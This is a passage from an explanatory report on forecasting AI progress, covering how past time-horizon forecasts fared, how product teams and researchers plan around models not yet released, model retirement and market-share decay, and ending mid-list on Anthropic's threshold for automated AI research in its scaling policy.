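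Cotra's guess could also be hard to check. It was about tasks like those in METR's old suite, and she doubted that METR could make enough long ones to test it. She also questioned whether the hours one person needs are still a good measure of difficulty for very long tasks. A team can divide up a month-long project much more easily than an hour of debugging. A colleague had therefore suggested measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need.

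Todd had already used Anthropic's index to predict that Mythos Preview would have a horizon of about 40 hours at 50% reliability and 6 hours at 80%. METR estimated the 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval that included 40 hours but was too wide to settle whether the forecast was right.

### Greenblatt's misses in both directions

At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought very fast progress was quite plausible, with perhaps an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he lowered his expectations and forecast that the horizon would double about every 170 days for the next two years, and would reach two working weeks around the start of 2028.

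This time his forecast was too low. At 170 days per doubling, GPT-5's horizon would grow to about 12 hours by September 2026, less than a third of GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours. Part of the gap comes from METR's original figure for GPT-5, since the same rate gives about 18 hours when starting from the revised figure of 214 minutes. The rest is because horizons doubled faster than he assumed. If they keep doubling every 3.6 months, frontier models will reach two working weeks around the beginning of 2027, a year earlier than he forecast.

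As evidence came in, he revised his probability that AI would fully automate its own research and development by about the end of 2028, from 25% at the start of 2025 to 15% that August, and then to just under 30% in Redwood Research's 2026 *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. There he also expected horizons of years or even decades by the end of 2026 on large software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. At 90% reliability he expected only hours or days. Because the expected horizon varies this much with the type of task and the reliability required, a forecast has to specify both.

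According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt also expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. If METR's central estimate of a factor of about two for Anthropic is right, Greenblatt's error was in step four, estimating the chance that the rate would change. The size of the speedup is less certain than a benchmark score, because METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

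### The AI 2027 authors' revisions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) described a future in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within 2027. The forecasters considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were later. They have since compared their forecast with actual progress, using two milestones. An automated coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. A superhuman AI researcher is an AI that a company would rather keep than its human research staff.

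| Date | Assessment or forecast | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace; dates had moved later during 2025 | Measured results for 2025 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder: Daniel Kokotajlo from late 2029 to mid-2028, Eli Lifland from early 2032 to mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | Progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace; dates slightly earlier | New measures, updated grading |
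| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the first grading of the scenario, found several kinds of error. The scenario predicted a SWE-bench Verified score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. The published chart of time horizons also contained a mistake. Actual progress was 0.66 times as fast as the line on the chart, but 1.04 times as fast as a typical run of the underlying model.

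The authors later decided that they had overestimated how much AI was speeding up software research in early 2025. Their estimate for the end of that year was therefore close to their original estimate for its beginning. One of them explained in a reply on Second Thoughts that the low grade mostly reflected this change in the starting level, not a change in the rate.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) shortened the estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 months for Kokotajlo and 4.5 months for Lifland.

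In August they changed the measure, because nobody knew what time horizon an automated coder would need. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) relies mainly on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. It assumes that the gain, uplift minus one, grows exponentially:

months to wait = T · log₂((target uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of five months, which gives a wait of 21 months and a date of May 2028. A survey of Anthropic's staff had put the present uplift at 4, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. An uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo treated as roughly the minimum, would push it back to spring 2030. A target uplift is easier to define than a target time horizon, but the present uplift is much harder to measure than the present time horizon.

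That weakness mattered three months later, when Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's assessment that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, a level five months ahead of the original scenario. Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, this had less than a 4% chance. Progress can't go from behind schedule to five months ahead in three months at anything like the measured rates, so most of the change must be a correction to the estimated level.

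The August forecasts allowed for mistakes in the model, but mainly for ones that would make its dates too early. Lifland moved his dates later to cover unknown errors, and Brendan Halstead cut the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%. The surprise instead pointed to earlier dates.

The November forecasts still depend heavily on the method. Continuing the recent rate of progress gives a superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027, while extending staff reports of their own speed-up gives mid-2028. The full model, restricted to cases that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027. All of these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He adds that small differences in acceleration can change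 the dates a lot.

### A pattern or a few cases?

Greenblatt, Cotra and AI 2027 mostly overestimated capability progress for 2025, but their forecasts made between mid-2025 and August 2026 mostly underestimated it. Both groups of errors could be explained by forecasters moving their expectations towards the latest results, lowering them after a slower year and raising them after a faster one. Cotra's March guess, which may be slightly high, also fits this explanation.

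This is thin evidence for a general rule. These forecasters know one another's work and rely on the same METR chart, so a change in its trend would affect all their forecasts at once. The survey's much larger group had no consistent bias on benchmarks in 2025. The State of AI Report has a longer record, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 yearly predictions, but it doesn't show whether the misses were too high or too low. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which also covers a longer period, grades eight major predictions from a 2024 essay that forecast human-level AI by 2027, but four are still open or too early to judge.

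The size of the forecast errors is more useful than their direction. Greenblatt's eight-hour scenario was 1.8 doublings of the time horizon too high, his 170-day trend was 1.7 doublings too low after 13 months, and Cotra's January median was already 0.7 doublings too low. A forecaster looking a year ahead should allow for an error of at least a factor of three in either direction. The 40-to-360-hour range in the worked example allows for about that much error.

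## How product teams plan around models not yet released

A product team has to decide now what its engineers will build, so even a forecast that may be wrong by a factor of three can help. The best-known advice comes from Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In Versolexis's transcript of a February 2026 podcast, Cherny tells founders to build for the model of six months from now. He advises them to look for something that models do badly today, because later models will do it well. A team that builds for today's model risks losing to a competitor that planned ahead.

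The second half of the advice is about scaffolding, the extra code and instructions that developers put around a model to make up for its weaknesses. Cherny estimates that scaffolding can improve performance by 10 to 20% in some fields, but that the gain disappears with the next model. A team can build the scaffolding and soon have to redo it, or wait a couple of months for a model that brings the same improvement without scaffolding.

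Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, gave similar advice in an April 2025 interview, which Lenny's Newsletter summarises in *OpenAI’s CPO on how AI changes must-have skills, moats, coding, startup playbooks*. He recommended "model maximalism", which means building for abilities that are only just emerging. He expected a better model within two months, according to Metacast's transcript, and Lenny Distilled quotes him telling teams whose product barely works to "keep going".

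Sherwin Wu, who runs engineering for OpenAI's developer platform, said in *OpenAI’s head of platform engineering on the next 12-24 months of AI* (2026) that the startups he had seen do really well had built for a model ability that was perhaps 80% of the way there. His example of wasted scaffolding was the vector store, a database that finds text by similarity of meaning. In 2023 many developers thought a model could use a company's documents only through one. Later models could search ordinary files with ordinary tools, but a supplier that had listened only to its customers would have kept building better vector stores.

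Cherny, Weil and Wu all gave this advice while working for companies that earn money when others build on their models. Anthropic's *Q&A* with one customer, the finance company Ramp, reports that Ramp's engineers also refuse to build for today's model, although Anthropic chose which customer to interview.

The advisers differ in how far ahead they look. Breunig, who writes about AI products, quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind saying that product people need to "intercept" where the technology may be in a year. The table converts each look-ahead period into growth in the time horizon, using both the recent and long-run doubling times.

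| Look-ahead | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months | Growth if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months (Weil) | 1.5× | 1.2× |
| 6 months (Cherny) | 3.2× | 1.8× |
| 12 months (Hassabis) | 10× | 3.3× |

A team that follows the six-month rule should therefore aim for tasks about two or three times as long as today's models can do.

### How Claude Code grew into its market

Cherny began in September 2024 with a small chat program, which he built to learn how to send requests to Anthropic's models. He built it in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands, because that was the least work. He then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a tool for running commands and asked it what music he was listening to. The model wrote a script that looked up the song in his music player, without being told how.

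The tool was not yet very useful for programming. According to a second Versolexis transcript, of an interview with Lenny Rachitsky, Cherny's internal announcement got two likes. His colleagues soon started using it, mainly to run routine commands and write simple tests.

Anthropic released Claude Code to the public in February 2025. Cherny says it was not an immediate hit, and that growth picked up when Claude Opus 4 came out in May. He recalls that the tool wrote about 30% of his code that month and all of it from November, when he was using Opus 4.5. In June 2026 he said he had not written a line by hand for about eight months (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The head of Claude Code hasn’t ‘written a line of code’*). Platformer describes Claude Code as the fastest-growing AI coding tool in the world by most measures.

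The team applied the rule to its own work. It stayed in the terminal because it thought no graphical interface would still be relevant in six months. It added and removed tools every few weeks, and by February 2026 no part of the program was more than six months old. When the team did build scaffolding, it kept the scaffolding simple. Plan mode, in which the model proposes a plan before it starts work, adds one sentence asking the model not to write code yet. Cherny wrote it in half an hour one Sunday night and predicted that users might not need it within a month, in which case little work would be wasted.

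His forecasts had mixed results. In May 2025 he predicted that programmers might not need a code editor by the end of the year, and he says he only extended an exponential trend. His figures support this if Claude Code wrote 10% of his code in February 2025, as he told one interviewer, because the share then tripled to 30% by May and was on course for 90% by August. But he told Rachitsky that the February share was 20%, and extending the trend from that figure gives only 68% by November. He also expected the terminal to be the tool's main interface for about three months, and it was still in use a year later.

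### What the advice assumes

Building for a future model pays off only if four things are true.

1. The missing ability will arrive.
2. It will arrive before the team runs out of money or users.
3. It will be reliable and cheap enough for the product.
4. The early builder will keep an advantage over teams that start after the new model's release.

Cherny had unusually good reasons to expect models to gain the ability. Anthropic had already decided to train its models first to code, then to use tools, and then to operate computers. He had also spent a month working on model training before he wrote the prototype. His employer was trying to produce the ability he was betting on, whereas an outside founder cannot see or change a laboratory's training plans.

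Progress is also uneven. *Model Maximalism*, which summarizes Weil's position and objections to it, points out that aesthetic judgment and social skills improve more slowly than coding. An ability can also exist in a model that isn't generally available, as with Anthropic's Mythos models.

### Is six months long enough?

The contract-checking company can test the rule on its own figures. If models improve by 14 to 15.6 ECI points a year, the model available in six months would handle about 74% of its test contracts, well below the 90% it wants. To reach 90% by then, today's model would already have to handle 82 or 83%. That requirement is close to Wu's rule of thumb and much stricter than finding a task that models do badly.

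Looser versions of the advice are also too optimistic by these estimates. Lenny Distilled quotes an unnamed product leader who expects things that work 20% of the time to work 100% of the time in six months to a year. On the company's curve, going from 20% to just 90% takes at least two and a half years. Even on ARC-AGI, where scores rise unusually steeply with ability, it takes more than a year. *Model Maximalism* gives the example of a model going from 70% to 95% in three months, a gain that would take about eight months on ARC-AGI and about 20 months on the contracts.

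The advisers' examples also took longer than six months. Opus 4 came out eight months after Cherny started his prototype, and he didn't hand over all his coding for another six months. Wu's example of a product that suddenly works had almost worked with o3, and it worked seven or eight months later with GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2. A startup that follows the rule should probably have enough money for at least a year.

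Cherny's claim about scaffolding also depends on the size of the gain. If code around the model raised the company's score from 60% to 70%, new models would match that score in about four months. If it raised the score to 80%, they would take about nine months, and Anthropic alone might release several models in that time.

### Price and reliability

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, estimate that the price of using a model with a given level of capability falls 71% a year, halving in under seven months. Almost all of the fall comes from new models. Developers rarely change the price of a model already on sale, and when they do, they raise it about as often as they cut it, so a team gets the lower price only by switching to a newer model.

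The newest ability may still cost too much at first. Tunguz calculated that the six models that handled 80% of the traffic in one week of August 2026 cost an average of $0.50 per million tokens, compared with $20 for Claude Fable 5. If prices fall 71% a year, that fortyfold gap takes three years to close. It can close faster, as when GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra at a fraction of the cost. Cherny says a stronger model can also be cheaper overall because it needs fewer tokens and less supervision.

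Reliability also takes time, since models reach 80% success about nine months after they reach 50%. Until then customers have a product that often fails, and *Model Maximalism* warns that a bad first impression can last after the weakness is fixed. It also excludes from its advice cases where a failure would be catastrophic. Missing a liability clause is nearly that serious, so the makers of a contract tool would need safeguards now, whatever they expected of the next model.

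### Does the early builder stay ahead?

A new, better model improves competitors' products too. Breunig gives the example of Lovable, a tool for building apps. Its chief executive reported that Claude 4 had fixed most of Lovable's errors, but the model also helped everyone else building such a tool. Latecomers can also catch up faster than before. For example, Anthropic used Claude Code to write Cowork, a version of Claude Code for people who don't program, in about ten days.

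Some evidence suggests that early customers stay. *State of AI* (2026) studied 100 trillion tokens of traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models. According to Empirical Economics of AI, it found that early groups of users stayed while later groups left at a high rate. But these users were choosing models, and they can change supplier more easily than a law firm can replace its contract software.

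Breunig thinks a product's data and user interface are harder for a new model to replace than its prompts. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, is less sure about data. He argues in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that much private data is valuable only because people spent years collecting it, and AI can now repeat that work cheaply. He makes an exception for data that customers trust a company to use on their behalf. By this reasoning, the contract company would gain more from permission to read its clients' past contracts than from a large general collection, which a competitor could rebuild with AI.

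### The bets nobody hears about

Claude Code is one success, and podcasts rarely interview founders who waited for an ability that never came. Cherny says most of the prototypes from his first month at Anthropic never shipped, and he thinks it is fine if 80% of ideas are bad.

Anthropic could tolerate that failure rate. If each bet has a 20% chance of success and the bets are independent, a company that can make five has a 67% chance of at least one success, while a startup with money for only one has a 20% chance. The same rule is therefore much riskier for the startup. Claude Code shows that the approach can work, but nobody seems to have counted how often it does.

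### Depending on another company's schedule

A product team can't choose when the next model is released or when the old one is retired. *When the Model Retires* (2026) points out that programmers can keep using an old software library but not a retired model. OpenAI scheduled GPT-4, o1, o4-mini and several other models to shut down on 23 October 2026. Anthropic retired every Claude 3 model between October 2025 and April 2026, with 60 to 114 days' notice.

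Zhang and colleagues examined 141 dated model versions from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral and found a median service life of 16 months. Two examples in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) match that median. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model behind Cherny's prototype, was in service from June 2024 to October 2025, and OpenAI plans to retire the original GPT-5 in December 2026, also after 16 months.

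### How quickly a model loses its place

Most customers stop using a model long before its developer retires it. Zhang and colleagues measured this with weekly OpenRouter data from February 2024 to October 2026, covering 358 model versions from 41 developers. They estimated each version's revenue by multiplying its tokens by its listed prices, then tracked its share of all revenue from its fourth week on sale, to allow time for customers to adopt it.

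The median frontier version lost half its share in 12 weeks and three quarters in 20. After a year it had about 4% of its starting share. Rivals' newer models took about four fifths of the lost share, and the developer's own took between a tenth and a third, depending on the method.

The speed varies greatly with what people use the models for. The table's third column comes directly from the study. The last column is a calculation from the study's figures that starts at each version's peak instead of its fourth week.

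| Use | Share of classified tokens | Half-life from week four | Half-life from the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 51% | 9 weeks | about 7 weeks |
| Technology | 22% | 14 weeks | about 10 weeks |
| Legal | 0.9% | 22 weeks | about 15 weeks |
| Role-play | 10% | 29 weeks (7 months) | about 12 weeks |
| Translation | 0.9% | no decay | about 14 months |

Translators keep adopting a new version for most of its first year, and this slow rise hides the later decline, so the result for translation doesn't mean that they never change models. The same effect makes role-play look slower than it is. Measuring from the peak instead makes half-lives look too short, because a version's best week is often partly luck. The true half-lives probably lie between the two columns. Programming has the shortest half-life in both.

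Zhang and colleagues explain the differences with a formula that links a model's decline to the rate of progress:

yearly decline = sensitivity to capability × (1 − the version's share) × yearly growth in rivals' capability

For a typical frontier version, the formula gives a yearly decline of 2.74 × 0.984 × 1.03 = 2.78 in natural logarithms, which is a loss of 94% in a year and a half-life of 13 weeks. If rivals improved twice as fast, the half-life would fall to six and a half weeks. Programmers are the most sensitive to capability, since a slightly better model may finish a task that the old one failed. The formula's predictions were close to the measured rates on average across 12 uses, though it wrongly predicted a clear decline for translation.

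The 12-week figure describes customers who can easily switch models. OpenRouter's customers are mostly software developers who want to be able to switch, and they can do so by changing one line of code. The data leave out large companies with negotiated contracts, which probably move more slowly, and the laboratories' own apps, such as ChatGPT, which usually switch to a new model on release.

### A smaller share of a larger market

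A large fall in market share need not mean a large fall in revenue, because revenue is the share multiplied by the size of the market. A version with 10% of a market worth $1 million a week earns $100,000 a week. If its share drops to 0.8% while the market grows to $12 million a week, it still earns $96,000 a week.

This is roughly what happened on OpenRouter. Its revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year, and the median version still on sale after that year earned only 8% less than at the start. Zhang and colleagues doubt that this holds elsewhere, because OpenRouter grew faster than the large AI companies. If the market had grown only as fast as those companies' revenue, the median version would have earned 67 to 78% less than at the start.

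*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) found that the share of OpenRouter traffic going to closed models from the four leading laboratories fell from 64% to 23%, even though traffic to those models grew almost fortyfold. This implies that total traffic grew about 110-fold. A product manager who sees a model's share fall sharply therefore can't infer that its users have left, because most of the change may come from new users who chose other models.

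### Build a workaround or wait?

Breunig uses the term "subsumption window" for the time between a product's launch and the release of a new model that can do the product's main job unaided. The same idea applies to a single workaround, which is worth building if its window is long enough for its benefits to exceed the effort of building it.

Suppose the contract company's best model can handle contracts that take a lawyer an hour, succeeding 80% of the time. Many of its clients' contracts take two hours. The engineers could split the long contracts into parts and check the results against each other. This workaround would take two months to build and three months of use to recover the cost of building it, so it is worth building only if at least five months will pass before a model can handle two-hour contracts unaided.

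The doubling time gives the wait for such a model, and subtracting the two months of building gives the window.

| | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Two-hour contracts (one doubling): model arrives after | 3.6 months | 7 months |
| Window for the workaround | 1.6 months | 5 months |
| Result, in months of benefit | loses 1.4 | gains 2 |
| Four-hour contracts (two doublings): model arrives after | 7.2 months | 14 months |
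| Window for the workaround | 5.2 months | 12 months |
| Result, in months of benefit | gains 2.2 | gains 9 |

For two-hour contracts, the company should build only if it thinks the faster rate is less than 59% likely, because the expected benefit of building is 2 − 3.4p months, where p is the probability of the faster rate. For four-hour contracts, it should build under either forecast. With these costs, waiting is better under both forecasts if the needed horizon is less than 1.6 times the present one, and building is better under both if it is more than 2.6 times. The company needs to decide which forecast to believe only if the needed horizon is between those limits.

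Several complications could change the answer for two-hour contracts.

The workaround stays useful until the company has tested and installed the new model. On OpenRouter, a new frontier model's share of an application's traffic peaks after about four weeks. A month's delay reduces the loss under the faster forecast to about 0.4 months, and a six-week delay removes it. A law that held back new models for 90 days would turn the loss into a gain. Slower progress on the company's own contracts than on benchmarks would do the same, and this is quite possible given the gap between test results and real work.

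If the workaround depends on the quirks of one model, and the model's developer gives 60 to 114 days' notice of its retirement just after the work begins, the company loses the model before the five months are up. The engineers should therefore avoid tuning a workaround to an old model.

Cheaper engineering has the largest effect. If AI agents cut the building time and cost to a quarter, the workaround would pay for itself within about five weeks of the decision, and the company should build it under either forecast. Better models shorten a workaround's life but also make it cheaper to build. Plan mode took half an hour to build, so it was worth having even if it lasted only a month. The advice against scaffolding applies most to large systems that take months to build, and least to small ones that a team can throw away.

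### Tests, parts and review dates

The calculation depends on how well each new model does a company's own work, so the company needs a private set of tests to run at every release. Weil considers writing such tests a core skill for product managers, because a product that works 60% of the time needs a different design from one that works 99.95% of the time.

A newer model can be more accurate on average and still make mistakes that an older one did not. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined cases in which an older version of Google's Gemini Flash correctly judged how well a document answered a search, but newer versions did not. In some of these cases, the newer model focused on a single keyword and missed what the document was about. A contract tool could fail in the same way if its model focused on the word "termination" and missed the clause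 that limits it.

The company should compare the models contract by contract. Suppose the old model gets 150 of 200 test contracts right and the new one gets 165, with 25 new successes and 10 new failures. The net gain of 15 is about two and a half times the difference chance alone would typically produce (√35, or about 5.9), so the improvement is probably real. A lawyer should still read the 10 new failures before the company switches, in case they include the most expensive mistakes.

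Each test should also run with and without the workaround. If the contract company's score doesn't drop without it, the engineers can remove it. Cherny suggests a similar approach to the file of instructions that Claude Code reads at the start of a session. He advises users whose file has grown too long to delete it, then add instructions back only when the model goes wrong. He expects users to need fewer instructions with every new model.

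This is much easier if teams can switch off the workaround separately and the rest of the product works with any model. Many products don't seem to have reached that point. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) found that only 35.8% of applications on OpenRouter used two or more models in April 2026, the latest month of its data. An application that uses one model may still replace it often. Zhang and colleagues followed 277 applications and found that frontier versions lost share inside them with a half-life of about 12 weeks. But a team that has never run its product on a second model won't find out what breaks until it has to switch.

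Plans also need review dates. Cat Wu of Anthropic told the programmer and blogger Simon Willison that two years earlier a product manager might have spent six months agreeing on a plan before anyone wrote code. According to Willison's transcript, she said the practice was now the opposite. Cherny looks only six months ahead, so a team that took six months to plan today would finish just as the model it had planned for came out. Weil said that OpenAI still made quarterly plans but readily dropped them.

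At a review, the company should count only the costs it can still avoid. Suppose it started the workaround for two-hour contracts and, after a month, becomes convinced that the faster forecast is right. It would not have started had it known this, but half the cost is already spent. The remaining half will pay off after a month and a half of use, and the workaround will be used for 1.6 months, so finishing is slightly better than stopping. If a model that handles two-hour contracts comes out during that first month, the company should stop at once.

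A review after two months probably won't show which forecast is right. The 80% horizon would have grown by 47% at the faster rate and 22% at the slower one, and a few dozen contracts are too few to distinguish those reliably. A more useful test is to run the newest model on the two-hour contracts without the workaround and see whether it gets 80% of them right.

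## How researchers plan when models improve during the project

A researcher can't swap a new model into a finished experiment the way a product team can swap one into its product. Suppose a law professor tests today's best model on the contract company's documents and finds that it gets 40% of them wrong. If she publishes 21 months later and models keep improving by 14 ECI points a year, the best model by then will get only about 7% wrong. Her 40% figure will still be correct for the model she tested, but her readers will be using a different model.

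### How old are the models in published studies?

In medicine, the most rigorous studies of language models are typically published nearly two years after the release of the newest model they name. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) examined 11,628 PubMed records and measured this delay for the 5,775 that named a model. The average rose from four months in early 2023 to eighteen in mid-2026. The median was 21 months for randomised trials and three months for preprints, which researchers post before peer review.

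Some of the rise was inevitable because a discontinued model gets older every month. If researchers had kept using the 2023 mix of model families, the average would have reached almost 33 months.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that trials fall behind because of the models researchers choose, not because trials take so long. Of the randomised trials, 62% tested a discontinued model family, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families still in development, trials were no further behind than other studies. But that group included only 22 trials, and the method may hide delays. Studies that named GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, had a median lag of only three months, so the method seems to assume that they used a recent version. If so, a trial that spent two years on the original GPT-4 would look almost up to date.

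A model's age is also an imperfect guide to its capability, because a new model may be small and cheap. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) instead compared the best model in each paper with the best public model at the time of the test. Across 12,668 papers in medicine, law, programming, education and science, the median gap was 10.45 ECI points, or nine months of progress at the current rate. The gap was growing by about four points a year.

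Most papers don't state when the tests took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate many of the dates. In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an ECI score, the median gap was only 3.52 points, or three months. Authors who record the date may take more care in choosing a model, so the typical gap is probably between the two figures. The gap then grows before publication. A model that was 3.5 points behind when it was tested is 17.5 points behind if the paper comes out a year later.

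Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the studies with newer models, and they warn that using models behind the frontier does not by itself make a study's findings wrong. A better model might still fail in the same way.

### Which findings last

Scores and failure rates go out of date fastest, but much depends on how researchers word the claim. "AI gets 40% of contracts wrong" may be false before the paper is published, while "This version, without tools, got 40% of the contracts wrong" stays true. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general. Only 18.4% of full papers give the date of the test, and only 21.2% of those on reasoning models disclose whether reasoning was switched on. Without these details, later readers can't place a score on a trend line. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist for reporting them.

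Research methods stay useful longer than results about particular models. METR has replaced many of its tasks since 2025, but it can still compare models by the length of the tasks they complete. Explanations of a test's flaws also last, because a programming test that rejects correct answers will do so whichever model takes it. An explanation of why a particular model fails is less likely to hold for the next generation, so researchers should check it again then.

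Trends across releases usually stay accurate longer than single scores. When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by more than half, but the long-run doubling time of about seven months barely changed. Trends eventually go out of date too, and seven months is too long a doubling time for the models of 2026.

### When to wait for something faster

If better tools are coming, a long project may finish sooner by starting later. In a playful 1999 paper, *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, Gottbrath, Bailin and three other astronomers at the University of Arizona worked out when this is true. They considered a researcher with a fixed budget who buys one computer and runs a whole calculation on it. They assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months, a version of Moore's law.

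Let N be the number of months the job would take on a computer bought today, s the number of months the researcher waits, and T the doubling time. The job then finishes after

finish = s + N · 2^(−s/T)

The first term is the wait and the second is the shorter run on the faster computer. At the start, one month of waiting shortens the run by N · ln 2 / T months. Waiting helps only if this saving is more than the month it costs:

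N > T / ln 2

With a doubling time of 18 months, the limit is 18 / 0.693, or about 26 months. With a doubling time of four months, it is about six months. For longer jobs, the best wait is

s = (T / ln 2) · ln(N · ln 2 / T)

After that wait, the remaining run always takes T / ln 2 months, however large the job was.

| Job length at today's speed | Speed doubles every 18 months | Speed doubles every 4 months |
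|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Start now | Start now (waiting saves almost nothing) |
| 12 months | Start now | Wait 4.2 months, finish after 10.0 |
| 24 months | Start now | Wait 8.2 months, finish after 14.0 |
| 41.2 months | Wait 12 months, finish after 38.0 | Wait 11.3 months, finish after 17.1 |

How well the rule works depends on how accurate the forecast is. *Simulations* (2012), which repeats the argument, warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. Suppose a researcher with a 12-month job waits 4.2 months because she expects speed to double every four months. If it doubles every seven months instead, she finishes after 12.1 months, no sooner than if she had started immediately. If speed doesn't improve, she finishes after 16.2 months.

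The rule also assumes that she can't change computers partway through, but someone who rents a model over the internet often can. If she starts the 12-month job now and always uses the newest model, with speed doubling smoothly every four months, she finishes after about 6.5 months, sooner than if she had waited for any length of time before starting. The waiting rule therefore applies mainly to studies that have to use the same model throughout, such as one that needs consistent labels for thousands of court decisions.

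A tool can be worth having even if it is soon out of date. *Computational Asteroseismology*, which cites the 26-month rule, describes a parallel computer built to study stars. Soon after its builders finished it, processor speeds had quadrupled, and a new machine with only 16 processors could have matched it. But the old machine had already made the research possible.

### A longer time horizon is not the same as faster research

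The four-month figure comes from time horizons. Doubling the horizon doesn't halve the time a study takes, because much of that time may be spent recruiting participants, getting ethical approval or waiting for replies.

If the model speeds up only a share a of the work, waiting shortens only that part, so the rule becomes

a · N > T / ln 2

If a model can speed up half the work in a 12-month study, that half is six months of work. Even if the speed of that work doubled every four months, waiting for better models would save almost no time.

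Research also seems to speed up more slowly than time horizons grow. METR estimates that Anthropic's overall progress only about doubled in speed in a year when time horizons grew about tenfold, even though its researchers had some of the best models in the world. METR's pilot did find that speed nearly doubled between models four months apart, but only on one well-defined task. If research speed doubles once a year, waiting helps only studies that would take more than about 17 months at today's speed, so most studies should start now.

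*METR Time Horizons* predicted that even the growth of the time horizon would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. METR's November figures show no slowdown yet.

Waiting does more harm when someone needs the results by a fixed date. In the earlier example of a 12-month job, with speed doubling every four months, suppose a ministry will decide on new rules in six months. A researcher who starts now will have finished half the work by then, while one who chooses the wait that would finish the whole job soonest will have finished 31%. The early starter stays ahead for about the first eight months.

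Waiting also does more harm when early results guide later work. Suppose the law professor would find in her first month that lawyers disagree about the right answer for a third of the contracts. If she waits four months before starting, she won't learn this and begin fixing it until the fifth. She would do better to collect the contracts, agree on the answers and run a small pilot now, then use the newest model for the main test.

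### Designing a study for several generations of models

The professor could also test three or four successive generations of models in the same way. She could then report how fast the failure rate is falling as well as its current level, and publish a forecast for the next release that anyone could check. She should test the older models first and keep all their answers, because developers typically withdraw a version after about 16 months.

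For clinical trials, Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest either naming the newest model when the researchers register the trial and adapting from there, or treating the model as a replaceable part. With the second approach, the trial would test whether doctors do better with an assistant of this kind, and the researchers would specify in advance when to upgrade it. They would need to keep assigning patients at random to both groups after each upgrade, so that every model has its own comparison group. Dividing the patients among several models makes the result for each one less precise. If a trial of 400 patients changes models halfway, each model's estimate rests on 200, and its margin of error is about 1.4 times as wide as it would be with all 400.

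A benchmark also needs tasks that today's models can't do. Otherwise, models soon saturate it and it can't measure further progress. The title of METR's November update by Kinniment and colleagues describes capabilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure". A blogger's guide for cybersecurity readers, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research ability have saturated.

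Researchers can use the ECI formula to estimate roughly how much headroom a benchmark needs. If a benchmark's slope is as steep as ARC-AGI's and the best model scores 50% today, frontier models should reach 90% in about nine months. If the best model scores 20%, they should reach 90% in about 15 months. With a slope as shallow as WeirdML's, the same gains should take about 24 and 38 months. A benchmark that mixes easy, hard and nearly impossible tasks therefore stays useful longer than one whose tasks are all equally hard, though it needs more tasks to distinguish similar models.

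Keeping the tasks private helps too, because it keeps the answers out of training data. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an audit of 255 studies of ChatGPT, which found that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million benchmark samples to the models within a year. But outsiders can't check private tasks for mistakes, and published benchmarks contain many. The professor could publish half her contracts and keep the other half private. If new models improve much more on the public half, they have probably seen the answers.

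### Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress

AI companies also have to plan for models they haven't built, and Anthropic has tied some of its safety plans to the rate of progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for automated research and development. Models can cross it in two ways. One is to become able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The other is to cause a "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions:

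1. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to progress at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and also at twice the fastest extended rate it saw before AI contributed much to the research. "Extended" means over at least three model generations.
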